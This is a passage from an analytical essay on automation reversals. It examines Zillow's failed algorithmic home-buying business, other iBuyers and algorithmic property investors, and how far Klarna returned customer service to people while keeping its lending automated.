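A company can overpay for the homes it buys even if its model's errors average out across all homes, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose a model values two houses at $400,000 each, but one is worth $380,000 because it has a damp basement and the other is worth $420,000 because it has a better view than its neighbours. The company offers $390,000 for each. The owner of the better house refuses, and the owner of the damp one accepts. The model was right on average, but the company has overpaid by $10,000 for the only house it bought.

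When home prices rise faster than an iBuyer's model predicts, its offers are too low and few owners accept. Many accept when price growth unexpectedly slows, because the offers are then too high. An iBuyer without a firm limit on its purchases will therefore buy most heavily when it is overpaying.

Some evidence suggests that this happened to Zillow. According to an employee in southern California cited by Inman (2021), Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted between 50% and 60%. Barton's much lower figure of about 10% covered serious sellers over the whole life of the business, whereas the employee may have been describing one region, a narrower group of sellers or the final rush. Even at 10%, Zillow risked overpaying, because the owners who accept are likely to be those whose offers are most generous.

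Bank of America's analysts examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had put up for sale. Fortune (2021) reported that the prices Zillow paid in Austin implied an average rise of 27% a year since the homes last sold, compared with 6% a year for the local market over five years. However, earlier owners may have improved some of these homes, and those that last sold shortly before the boom would show unusually fast growth. Either adverse selection or plain overbidding could explain the figures, since overbidding would also have attracted more sellers.

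### Renovation backlogs

The renovation backlog behind the October pause was real, and Zillow attributed it to a shortage of workers and materials. Third-quarter home-buying revenue was $1.2 billion, below the $1.45 billion midpoint of Zillow's forecast, mainly because the company could not prepare and sell enough homes.

The direct cost of holding unsold homes was too small to explain the losses. Zillow wrote down about $31,000 for each home in stock, and at $61 a day, a home would have to sit unsold for about seventeen months to cost that much. The indirect cost of waiting was greater, because prices could move further from the forecast with every extra week.

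The shareholders alleged that Zillow itself caused much of the backlog by giving contractors smaller jobs at lower rates until many of them cut back their work for Zillow or refused new projects. Zillow's accounts are consistent with this, showing average renovation spending of $7,400 per home sold in the third quarter of 2021, down from $13,800 a year earlier. But the fall in spending could have other causes, because homes that need little work sell first and buyers in a hot market may accept an old kitchen.

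### Managers who raised the offers

The shareholders' most important allegation is that Zillow's purchasing managers raised the prices its algorithm set. They said that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021 and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, Zillow missed its buying targets in June because the algorithm underestimated how fast prices were rising. Under Project Ketchup, the managers added "overlays" of as much as 7% to the algorithm's price. Midpage, a legal research service, gives the range as 4% to 8% in its summary of a 2022 ruling in the case. Meanwhile, Zillow told investors that it was buying more homes because of better pricing models and strong demand.

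A 7% overlay would add $24,800 to a price of $354,500, three and a half times the $7,100 profit in the worked example. Zillow's write-down was a similar percentage, about 7.5% of what it had spent on its unsold homes. This similarity by itself is weak evidence that overlays caused the loss, because slower price growth would have caused some of it anyway. Measuring how much the overlays cost would require a record of which homes carried one.

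If the algorithm was underestimating prices in the spring, a manager who knew the local market had good reason to raise its offers. It was risky to raise offers across the board to reach a volume target and keep them raised as the market cooled. Parker's admission that Zillow chose to buy faster while its forecasts lagged supports part of this account independently of the lawsuit.

No court has decided whether the allegation is true. Zillow denied fraud and argued that it had disclosed the pricing risks from the start, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. A federal judge in Seattle let most of the case proceed in December 2022. In August 2024, the judge allowed it to go forward on behalf of everyone who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money as a result. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld that decision. On 5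 October, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), which left the company facing a trial in September 2027.

On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle a shareholder class action, without admitting wrongdoing. Insurance will cover about $48 million of that, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). The settlement is not final. The shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said it would ask the court for preliminary approval, after which investors can object or withdraw before the judge makes a final ruling.

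If the shareholders are right, the algorithm was only partly responsible for the failure, because people set the growth target, raised the prices and put pressure on the contractors. If they had kept to the algorithm's lower offers, Zillow would probably have bought fewer homes and lost less on them. But it would also have remained too small to cover its overheads, so following the algorithm might not have saved the business.

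The need for scale probably links the other causes. It gave managers a reason to buy more homes, and higher offers attracted more sellers, especially owners whose homes were worth less than the model's estimates. Contractors could not keep up, and Zillow still held thousands of homes when price growth slowed.

On this account, Zillow is weaker evidence for either reading of exits. Managers had authority over the algorithm throughout, so they did not have to take back control to close the business. They had allegedly already used that authority to push prices up. This account also makes the algorithm even harder to compare with human valuers, because the algorithm and the managers set the loss-making prices together.

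### What made it possible to leave

Zillow Offers brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter and none of its profit. Closing it made Zillow much smaller and better off. The older business, which sells advertising and services to estate agents and landlords, had kept growing. Zillow expected it to take in $1.9 billion in 2021, up from $1.2 billion in 2018, and to make $833 million in adjusted earnings. A company that only bought and sold homes would have had to close.

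Zillow also had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so it could absorb the losses without selling every home at once at any price. Barton was a founder and the largest individual shareholder, which probably made it easier for him to admit failure than for a hired manager. Other shareholders reacted badly, and the share price fell 32% in two days.

Zillow could recover much of its money by selling the houses it had bought, whereas a firm that has paid to dismiss its clerks and build software to replace them has nothing comparable to sell. Zillow's remaining homes were worth over $1 billion more than it owed on its credit lines, and Parker expected to sell most of them by the middle of 2022. He thought the wind-down would at least break even in cash terms.

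Leaving was still slow and expensive, even though Zillow did not restore human pricing. It had already signed contracts with sellers, so after announcing the closure it expected to buy nearly 9,000 more homes, at a loss of roughly $28,000 each. It also expected to spend $175 million to $230 million on severance, leases, loan agreements and other closing costs. With the losses on homes, the total came to between $719 million and $799 million, close to a year's adjusted earnings from the older business. The settlement would add about $165 million after insurance.

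Zillow stopped using an algorithm to buy homes with its own money but kept publishing the algorithm's estimates, called Zestimates, for buyers, sellers and agents, who decide for themselves what a home is worth. An estimate that is 5% too high can still mislead them, but it no longer leads Zillow to buy the house. On the call announcing the closure, Barton said that continually improving the Zestimate was fundamental to attracting visitors to the company's apps and sites, which had more than 220 million visitors a month.

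## What happened to algorithmic home-buying after Zillow left

Zillow's main home-buying rivals, Opendoor, Offerpad and Redfin, continued buying homes after Zillow announced its exit in November 2021. If they prospered, Zillow's exit would suggest that a firm can abandon profitable automation and survive. Zillow had little to lose by leaving if they struggled too.

### How the rivals fared

Redfin, mainly a property brokerage, closed its home-buying arm, RedfinNow, in November 2022. Like Zillow, it kept its older business and stopped buying homes altogether instead of asking human valuers to take over.

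Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, seemed at first to benefit from Zillow's absence. In the second quarter of 2022 it sold 10,482 homes, three times as many as a year earlier, and took in $4.2 billion, according to InvestorPlace's *Opendoor Technologies Looks a Lot Better Following This Zillow Partnership* (2022). Even so, it made a net loss of $54 million.

Then mortgage rates climbed and the housing market slowed. Opendoor lost money on 42% of its transactions in August 2022, and on 76% of those in Phoenix, according to research by the data company YipitData cited in Calculated Risk's *Bloomberg* (2022). These figures compare only purchase and resale prices. They leave out the fees Opendoor charged sellers, which would lower the percentages, and its renovation and marketing costs, which would raise them.

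Opendoor has since become much smaller. The figures below come from Real Estate News (2025) and Opendoor (2026).

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 3,504 | 3,615 | $1.38 billion | $78 million |
| Second quarter 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | $1.57 billion | $29 million |
| Third quarter 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | $915 million | $90 million |
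| Second quarter 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | $883 million | $162 million |

Opendoor nearly lost its Nasdaq listing in 2025, according to Meenan's *Opendoor Floats Plan to ‘Rebuild’ During Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). An activist investor, Eric Jackson, helped oust its chief executive, Carrie Wheeler. Her successor, Kaz Nejatian, complained that consultants had been making decisions that belonged to executives, according to Inman (2025). But he responded to the losses with more automation, and Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) presented a plan to reach profitability through software and AI. Opendoor behaved like a firm that expects its next algorithm to be better and so has a reason to keep automating through its losses.

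The early results were mixed. In Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026), Nejatian credited the company's progress to more accurate pricing, faster resales and more selective buying. By the second quarter of 2026, its gross margin had risen to 9.7% from 8.2% a year earlier, or about $37,000 per home sold, but after all other costs it lost about $69,000 per home sold. As with Zillow's figures for 2021, that loss includes the cost of unsold homes, so it overstates the loss on a typical sale.

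Opendoor bought nearly twice as many homes as it sold that quarter, and its inventory rose from about 3,400 homes to 5,459. Zillow had been in a similar but more extreme position in 2021. A rapid rise in mortgage rates late in the third quarter of 2026 then slowed home sales. Offerpad, a far smaller company, cut its purchases and reported revenue of $78.1 million, below its forecast of at least $90 million (Johansen, 2026, *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Opendoor filed its third-quarter results on 5 November, and by the next morning its shares were down 13% to $1.56 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing*).

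### Algorithmic offers return to Zillow

In August 2022, nine months after it announced the end of Zillow Offers, Zillow partnered with Opendoor. Owners using Zillow's apps or website would be able to request a cash offer from Opendoor, compare it with a sale on the open market, and discuss the options with a licensed Zillow adviser (Opendoor, 2022). Zillow would collect a referral fee whenever a customer accepted an offer, according to The Mortgage Note's *Zillow Partners With Once-Rival Opendoor*.

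For a homeowner, the service Zillow had abandoned was back in almost the same place, a return that can be called reincarnation. Zillow's position was quite different, because Opendoor now set the price, paid for the house, and bore the loss if the offer was too high.

The partnership fits the profit reading better than the reversibility reading. A company that left home-buying because it wanted people to set prices would have been unlikely to promote another company's algorithm. Zillow wanted to avoid the risk and capital needs of buying homes, and collecting a referral fee involves little of either.

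Opendoor gained access to Zillow's huge audience, which Zillow had little reason to share while it was buying homes itself. Some owners who would have sold to Zillow probably sold to Opendoor instead. But any benefit to Zillow's rivals did not make them lastingly profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor sold less than 25% as many homes as in the same period of 2022 and lost three times as much money.

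### Why fast offers are hard to price

Rising mortgage rates explain some of these losses, but economists had identified weaknesses in the business before rates rose. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) uses property records from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. It compares about 6,000 homes bought by iBuyers with similar homes sold in the same postcode and quarter. It then fits a mathematical model of the housing market to the data to estimate how much business an iBuyer would win if it worked differently.

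In the 2022 version of the paper, iBuyers resold homes for about 5% more than they had paid. Most of this spread came from paying 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes, or about $9,000 on an average house. They also resold for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. In addition, they charged sellers a fee, which at Opendoor averaged about 7.5% of the home's value, compared with 6% or less for a traditional agent. The spread does not show that iBuyers made a profit, because it leaves out wages, interest, renovation and property taxes.

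Owners accepted these terms because they could sell almost at once, whereas homes sold through a listing took 91 days on average. But an iBuyer that makes an offer within hours has no time for a thorough inspection. Its algorithm works from recorded features such as floor area and age, and can miss a fine view or a neglected house next door. The owner knows about these, which creates the adverse selection that probably hurt Zillow. The iBuyer lowers its offers to cover the hidden faults. More owners of good homes then refuse, so a larger share of the homes it can buy have faults, and it has to lower its offers again.

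The iBuyers in the study seem to have understood this danger, because they avoided homes that were hard to value. Buchak and colleagues identified such homes by fitting a simple pricing formula to sales from before the iBuyers arrived and checking which kinds of home it priced least accurately. Even in cities where they were active, iBuyers bought none of the quarter that were hardest to value. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, since an empty house costs money and a leak can go unnoticed. Their service was therefore available mainly to owners who could have sold fairly easily without it.

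The model indicates how little room an iBuyer has for error or delay.

| Type of dealer in the model | Share of home sales |
|---|---|
| iBuyer that completes a purchase in 15 days | About 5% |
| Equally accurate, but ten days slower | Under 1% |
| Equally accurate, but takes 90 days | About 0% |
| Equally fast, but with cruder valuations | Under 2% |
| iBuyer that has tenants in its homes until they sell | About 14% |

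Even perfect technology would raise iBuyers' market share to only about 20%. In a later Columbia Business School article, *Future residential real estate transactions*, one of the economists wrote that a valuation error of just over 5% of a home's value can make an iBuyer's market share collapse.

These estimates help compare Zillow's algorithm with human valuers, which cannot be done from Zillow's own accounts. If valuers had needed even ten extra days to match the algorithm's accuracy, most customers would have gone elsewhere. A human-run Zillow Offers might have lost less money, but only because it would have bought very few homes. On these figures, Zillow had no profitable human process to go back to, and a firm in that position does better to leave the business. However, the model simplifies how companies handle speed and accuracy, and some of Zillow's competitors combined software with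 human judgement.

Buchak and colleagues also applied their model to Zillow's last months. In June 2021, half of listed homes found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. When ordinary sales are that quick, sellers gain little from an iBuyer's speed, and those who still accept its discounted offers are mostly owners whose homes it has overvalued. In a simulated market of this kind, about 80% of the homes that the iBuyer judged sound had hidden faults. Under the model, an iBuyer should buy less in these conditions, as Zillow's rivals appear to have done in late 2021 while Zillow expanded. The economists added this account after Zillow had left, so it did not predict the exit, but it fits the evidence that Zillow's managers were trying to buy more homes.

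Zillow suffered little for leaving, most likely because the business was weak for everyone. Its rivals kept their algorithms but did not make much money from them, so none could use that success to hurt Zillow after it gave up its own. Zillow's exit therefore provides very little evidence about what happens to a firm that leaves a business where algorithms succeed.

### Landlords and the investors who kept their own judgement

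In the model, an iBuyer's share nearly triples if it can rent out its homes, which suggests that algorithms may suit landlords better than companies that resell quickly. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied property investors in Georgia, Tennessee, North Carolina and South Carolina from 2009 to 2021 and identified 35 that used algorithms to choose and price homes. The largest were landlords such as Invitation Homes and Amherst Residential. Amherst's system assessed about 500 new listings a day and gave staff a ranked list each morning, so people still helped make the final choice.

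Simply comparing places with and without such investors would be misleading, because they might choose places where prices were already rising. Raymond instead used the dates when 400 counties moved their property records from paper to computer. Pricing algorithms need digital data, so digitisation made algorithmic investment cheaper, and its timing depended largely on local bureaucracy. Counties also scanned their records in batches, so Raymond could compare houses that had digital records with similar houses nearby that still had only paper ones.

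Before housing records were digitised, algorithmic investors bought almost no homes. Within three years of digitisation, they were buying about 2% of all homes sold, or a fifth of all homes bought by investors. They bought homes with digital records and largely ignored similar homes nearby without them, which is good evidence that they were responding to the data rather than to a local boom.

Total purchases by investors who relied on human judgement stayed the same, but these investors bought different homes. Raymond trained a pricing model on earlier sales and ranked houses by the difference between their sale price and the model's prediction. Among the sixth of houses that had sold for far more than predicted, probably because of qualities missing from the records, purchases by human investors rose by about 25%. Algorithmic investors bought hardly any of these houses. Among the sixth that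 the model overvalued most, purchases by human investors fell by about 25%.

Market selection can thus leave room for people where they know something the algorithm does not. That room may be shrinking. The study ends in 2021, and Raymond notes that newer AI and data sources have since made prediction tools more powerful. A steady total could also hide the failure of many firms.

The algorithms also changed what other buyers paid. Before digitisation, homes with Black or Hispanic sellers sold for about 5.8% less than similar nearby homes with white sellers, and afterwards the gap was 3.2%. Algorithmic investors paid much the same whatever the seller's race, and competition from them seems to have raised other buyers' offers. Among human investors, the gap fell from 8.9% to 1.9%. A firm that returned such decisions to people might therefore bring back errors the algorithm had avoided.

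Average prices rose by about 3% after digitisation. *Dance with Algorithms* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2023) found that iBuyers across the country raised local home prices by 4.1%, whereas the model of Buchak and colleagues implies a rise of 0.8%. The estimates cover different places and kinds of buyer, but all three indicate that algorithms can affect people who never use them.

A large landlord that dropped its algorithm while its competitors kept theirs would be a much better test of reversibility than Zillow. Raymond found no firm that switched in either direction during those thirteen years, so as far as she could tell, the investors using their own judgement at the end of the period had never relied on an algorithm. But she classified firms from public documents, staff profiles and interviews, and could have missed one that switched quietly.

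## How far Klarna returned to human customer service

Klarna kept its business running after it automated customer service, so it could hand the work back to people, which Zillow never tried. Klarna's own documents and its chief executive's interviews indicate that it handed back much less than headlines in May 2025 suggested.

### What the assistant took over

Klarna built its assistant on OpenAI's technology and announced it on 27 February 2024, a month after it went live. According to Klarna (2024), the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in 23 markets in that month, which was two-thirds of the company's chats and the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers came back with the same problem 25% less often than before. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

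Klarna's assistant looks more important when measured by its share of chats than by the number of agents it replaced. Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna normally needed about 3,000 agents and now needed a little over 2,000. The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but therefore replaced only about a quarter of the agents' work. Either it mostly handled quick questions, or the agents did much of their work outside chat.

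The fall in the time to resolve a request, from 11 minutes to under two, also overstates the labour saved on each chat. If 700 agents working 160 hours a month could have handled 2.3 million conversations, each conversation would have taken about three minutes of an agent's time. Siemiatkowski explained the gap in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, where he put the old average at 14 minutes. Human agents handle several chats at once, he said, so customers spend most of that time waiting for a reply. The assistant answers immediately, which customers like, but it saves Klarna much less work than the fall in resolution time suggests.

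Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service firms and what it now expected to pay them. That figure may therefore leave out the cost of building and running the assistant. The $40 million was about 2% of Klarna's yearly revenue.

Some of the gain came from Klarna's low starting point. Siemiatkowski later admitted that the company had not been especially good at automated phone menus and help pages, the trade journalist Floyd March reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025). Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documentation accurately and soon passed him to a person. He described it as a filter in front of customer support (Ivanova, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, 2025). Better help pages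 might have produced part of the same saving without AI.

Klarna's first use of the technology in customer service was closer to algorithmic decision-making than the chatbot was. When a customer says a parcel never arrived and the shop says it sent one, Klarna has to decide who bears the cost, which Siemiatkowski compared to running a small court. One of Klarna's teams built a tool that gathered the evidence and helped staff, who still made the decisions. The team had always had a backlog, but about two months after the tool was introduced, it had run out of cases. The same team then built the chatbot. Klarna listed disputes among the subjects the chatbot handled but did not say whether it could settle one alone.

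### The 700 employees Klarna did not fire

In a popular version of the story, Klarna fired 700 customer service employees, regretted it and hired them back. Even CX Dive, a trade publication that reported the 2025 change in some detail, wrote that Klarna had laid off workers when it turned to AI.

The 700 agents were a measure of workload. Klarna bought its customer service from large contractors, so it did not employ the agents and could not have fired them. It did lay off about 800 of its own staff in 2022, which may have caused the confusion. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of those laid off worked in customer service and that the layoffs happened because investors' mood had changed. The assistant could not have been the reason, because it went live more than a year after he first tried ChatGPT in November 2022.

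The contractors' agents may still have suffered. Klarna needed several hundred fewer of them almost at once, an effect Siemiatkowski said he had never seen from any other improvement to a Klarna product. He added that as far as he knew nobody had lost a job, because the contractors had plenty of other clients, but he was poorly placed to know, since any redundancies would have been at the contractors rather than at Klarna.

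### The hiring freeze

Klarna stopped recruiting in October 2023, about three months before the assistant went live, and let its workforce shrink as people left. Fortune (2024) reported that by December 2024 the total wage bill was falling and Siemiatkowski had won employees over by promising them part of the savings in higher pay. Klarna's headcount fell from 5,527 in December 2022 to 3,422 in December 2024.

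Siemiatkowski has often credited AI for Klarna's staff cuts. But he also linked them to losses that he blamed partly on his own overhiring, according to Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*. If Klarna had hired too many people, it would have had reason to shrink even without AI.

Most of Klarna's customer service agents worked for contractors, so they were not included in its headcount. Klarna could have doubled or halved the number of agents without much effect on its number of employees. News reports nevertheless often cite the falling headcount alongside the chatbot, as if it measured the chatbot's effect.

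### What changed in May 2025

Siemiatkowski made his admission about cost and quality in an interview that Bloomberg published on 8 May 2025. A year earlier, when the Sequoia interviewers asked him whether the service had become consistently worse in any way, he said no.

Siemiatkowski's promise that customers could always reach a human repeated what Klarna had said in its original announcement, that customers could still choose a live agent. He told Sequoia that about 30% of customers did not use the assistant, most often because they opened the chat by typing "Agent". He thought bad experiences with other companies' chatbots had put them off.

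Klarna planned to use a new kind of customer service agent in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". Freelancers would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna wanted students, professionals and entrepreneurs, and hoped that some would be keen Klarna users. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that two people had started and that Klarna planned to eventually replace its outsourced agents with such recruits.

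A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

Siemiatkowski may have been at least as unhappy with Klarna's outsourced agents as with its chatbot, though many readers took his remark about quality as a verdict on the chatbot. According to March, he complained later that month that customer service had long relied on outsourced agents who knew little about the product and followed rigid templates. Klarna had chosen both the contractors and the chatbot partly because they were cheap. Replacing the contractors' staff with better-paid freelancers would correct the choice of contractors without reversing the choice to use a chatbot.

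Within days Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna had retreated. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was handling 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people. He said it was also taking on harder requests, such as telling customers why Klarna had rejected them for certain services, which it could not do at launch. The new recruits, he said, would handle demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced. But he conceded that he tended to expect changes within three months that would probably take three years.

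In September, as Klarna prepared to list its shares in New York, he sounded more contrite. In Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), he said that Klarna may have gone too far in using AI to cut costs at the expense of service and product improvement, and had spent six months correcting course. He also said that investors would look for growth and would not cheer small savings. His emphasis seems to have depended on his audience, so the operating figures are a better guide to what Klarna did.

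### Measuring the reversal

If people had taken back much of the work, the assistant's share of chats and the number of agents whose work it did should have fallen. Spending on customer service should also have risen faster than Klarna's business, because people cost more than the assistant. The table compares the earliest and latest figures for each measure.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
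|---|---|---|
| Chats the assistant handles | Two-thirds (February 2024) | Two-thirds (May 2025) |
| Full-time agents it stands in for | 700 (February 2024) | 850 (February 2026) |
| Average time to resolve a chat | Under 2 minutes (February 2024) | 2 minutes (May 2025) |
| Customer satisfaction | Same as human agents (February 2024) | Same as human agents (May 2025) |
| Cost of customer service and operations per transaction | About 19 cents (second quarter of 2025) | About 17 cents (second quarter of 2026) |
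| Employees | 5,527 (December 2022) | About 2,800 (end of 2025) |

None of these figures moved in the direction you would expect if Klarna were returning to human customer service. On the November 2025 earnings call where he gave the figure of 853 agents, Siemiatkowski also said the assistant had saved about $60 million, according to the trade website CXM (2025). It is unclear whether he meant one year's saving or the total since launch. In February 2026, at an event held by Charter, a publication about work, he put the number of agents at 850.

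The assistant's agent equivalent rose by 22% between the start of 2025 and November, from 700 to about 850. This does not prove that the assistant handled a larger share of chats either. Klarna (2026) reported 118 million active customers at the end of 2025, 28% more than a year earlier. If the assistant had kept the same share of a growing number of chats, its agent equivalent would have risen by about as much.

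The agent-equivalent figure is also hard to interpret because Klarna has not explained how it calculates it. In early 2024, Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 per agent. In May 2025, it equated 1.3 million requests with the work of 800 agents, or about 1,600 per agent. Outsiders cannot tell whether requests became harder, one request can involve several conversations, or Klarna changed how it counts them.

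Several of the May 2025 figures match those of February 2024 suspiciously closely. Klarna again reported that the assistant handled two-thirds of chats, cut repeat enquiries by 25% and reduced response times from 11 minutes to two. Its spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since launch, which matches the same fall from 11 minutes to two. The assistant may have performed identically for over a year while taking on harder questions, or Klarna may have repeated its launch figures, which would not show whether quality had slipped in between.

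The satisfaction figure would be weak evidence even if it were recent. According to March, Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that the assistant often did better on basic tasks, such as checking a payment, but that satisfaction with complex problems tended to be higher when a skilled person handled them. The assistant gets more of the easy questions, so its average score can match that of human agents even if customers with complex problems are less satisfied with it. A fair test would randomly assign similar questions to the assistant or to a person. Klarna has not published such a test, its satisfaction scores, or the proportion of customers who give a score.

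Klarna also does not regularly disclose how many people now answer its customers, how many of them are freelancers, how often the assistant passes a chat to a person, or how many customers give up. Its results announcement for the second quarter of 2026 gave no figure for the assistant's share of chats or for customer satisfaction (Klarna, 2026). Every number about the assistant's performance comes from the company or its chief executive, who had a share listing to promote for much of this period.

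The financial figures are firmer, since they come from published accounts. Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier, while the value of purchases through Klarna rose by 18%. Average daily transactions grew from about 3.0 million to 3.8 million, so the cost per transaction fell by roughly a tenth. This is only an estimate, because the transaction counts may cover longer periods than the quarter and the spending includes work other than answering customers. But a large-scale return to human customer service would probably have raised the cost per transaction.

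Employee numbers kept falling as well. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Klarna was hiring again and had more than two dozen vacancies. Semafor had reported that 10 to 15 employees were leaving each week, so filling those vacancies would have replaced about two weeks' departures. By the end of 2025 the workforce was 49% smaller than in late 2022. Siemiatkowski expected it to fall from about 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). About a fifth of employees leave each year, so the workforce would fall below 2,000 within two years if Klarna replaced none of them. His forecast therefore leaves room for some hiring.

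Klarna's latest results do not suggest that customers are using it less because it relies on the assistant. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 12% and the net loss narrowed in the third quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports that purchases rose by 24% in the United States and 7% elsewhere. But the number of shops offering Klarna had grown by 59%, which could easily hide any purchases lost because of a frustrating chatbot.

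### Why lending stayed automatic

Klarna makes its most consequential automated decisions at the checkout, not in the customer service chats that attracted the publicity. When a shopper asks to pay later, Klarna decides within seconds whether to lend the money. Before its share listing, it told investors that this process was fully automated and that it assessed every transaction in real time. By early 2026 it was handling about 3.4 million transactions a day, though not all of them were loans, because some customers pay in full at once.

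There is no sign that Klarna has returned any of these decisions to people. Klarna told bond investors in its *Base prospectus for a Swedish medium term note programme* (2026) that it used its own scoring model for credit assessments and adapted it to each country's rules and customers. Stricter European rules on credit checks, which now cover even short loans, have since forced Klarna to collect more information about its users, according to TT Nyhetsbyrån's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026). This gives the model more data but does not in itself mean that a person makes the decision.

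A full return to human review of transactions would be impractical. If a person spent two minutes on each of Klarna's 3.4 million daily transactions, the company would need about 14,000 people on duty every day, five times its workforce. At the freelancers' starting pay, assuming it is hourly, two minutes would cost $1.37. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna earned about $1.29 on each transaction after processing, funding and credit losses, so the reviewer's pay alone would exceed that margin. Shoppers would also have to wait at the checkout, and many would pay another way.

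By the profit rule, human loan officers would be less profitable than the algorithm and would also lose money. To use them for every purchase, Klarna would have to give up small, instant loans, much as Zillow gave up buying homes. In customer service, by contrast, people are slower and more expensive but can still do the job, and a customer with a disputed payment will wait several minutes for an answer.

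Klarna also kept using more than 2,000 outsourced customer service agents after the assistant arrived. If the assistant had failed, it could easily have returned to human service by buying more of their time. It had no similar reserve of staff for its lending process, which it described as fully automated, and training thousands of loan officers would take far longer than adding shifts at a call centre.

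Mistakes in lending also come to light sooner than mistakes in customer service. Klarna's loans last about 40 days on average, and 84% run for three months or less, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If Klarna uses the model to lend to the wrong people, missed payments soon reveal it and the company can adjust the model. Credit losses rose from 0.49% of purchases in 2024 to 0.63% in 2025, which Klarna attributed to its growth in the United States and to longer loans. In the second quarter of 2026, its provision for such losses was 0.52%. A customer who gives up on a chatbot and stops using Klarna leaves no such clear record, which may be one reason the company was slow to see a problem with service quality.

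Each lending mistake also costs Klarna little. It gives new customers a low limit and raises it as they repay, and the average customer owed $80 in mid-2025. Zillow, by comparison, could lose $12,200 on one house if it sold for 5% less than its model forecast. Klarna can accept many small errors as long as its predictions are right on average, so it has little financial reason to pay a person to prevent them. A wrongful refusal loses Klarna only a little revenue, but it may matter more to the customer.

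Klarna could, however, return some lending decisions to people. If it sent them the 1% of transactions for which its model's predictions were least certain, it would need about 140 reviewers on duty each day. At the same pay, they would cost roughly $17 million a year, about 6% of the adjusted operating profit that Klarna forecast for 2026. Proper reviews might take longer than the two minutes assumed here and cost several times as much. Klarna could probably still afford them, so the volume of its lending does not explain why people make none of the decisions, though it does explain why they do not make all of them.

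### An added tier of human service

Klarna's change would count as even a partial revocation only if people had taken back some of the assistant's work, and no public account shows that they did. The freelancers were to handle conversations that contractors' employees already handled, and Siemiatkowski said the assistant was moving into more complex support at the same time. Klarna therefore added a small tier of better-paid human service, which it hoped would eventually replace the contractors' cheaper service.

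Klarna had still not completed the replacement nine months later, in February 2026, when it told bond investors that it continued to outsource parts of its customer service. That same month, Siemiatkowski told Charter's audience that Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers to work for a few hours at a time, and called this its most exciting project. He expected human support to become a form of VIP treatment, with AI helping the staff and handling the simplest requests. Charter did not report how many customers had signed up.

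The profit reading explains nearly all of this. A chatbot is cheap and good enough for simple questions, while a knowledgeable person may keep a customer who would otherwise leave. A firm that cared only about profit would divide the work in roughly this way, and Siemiatkowski justified the change by citing Klarna's brand. The episode also slightly supports the reversibility reading, because it shows that a firm that automates only part of a function can expand the human part cheaply. But Klarna could do this only because contractors kept thousands of trained agents available. If the contractors' other clients also automate, the contractors may stop training agents, and Klarna would find it harder to expand human service again.

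Klarna has meanwhile expanded its use of AI. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that is meant to handle returns, book restaurants, and find and buy products for the customer (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

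## Other firms that put people back after automation disappointed

Journalists say Klarna and several other companies regretted replacing people with AI. Ford, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, McDonald's and Amazon also put, or appeared to put, people back in charge of work they had given to an algorithm. How easily people could resume the work depended largely on how much of it each company had handed over and for how long.

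### Ford's veteran engineers

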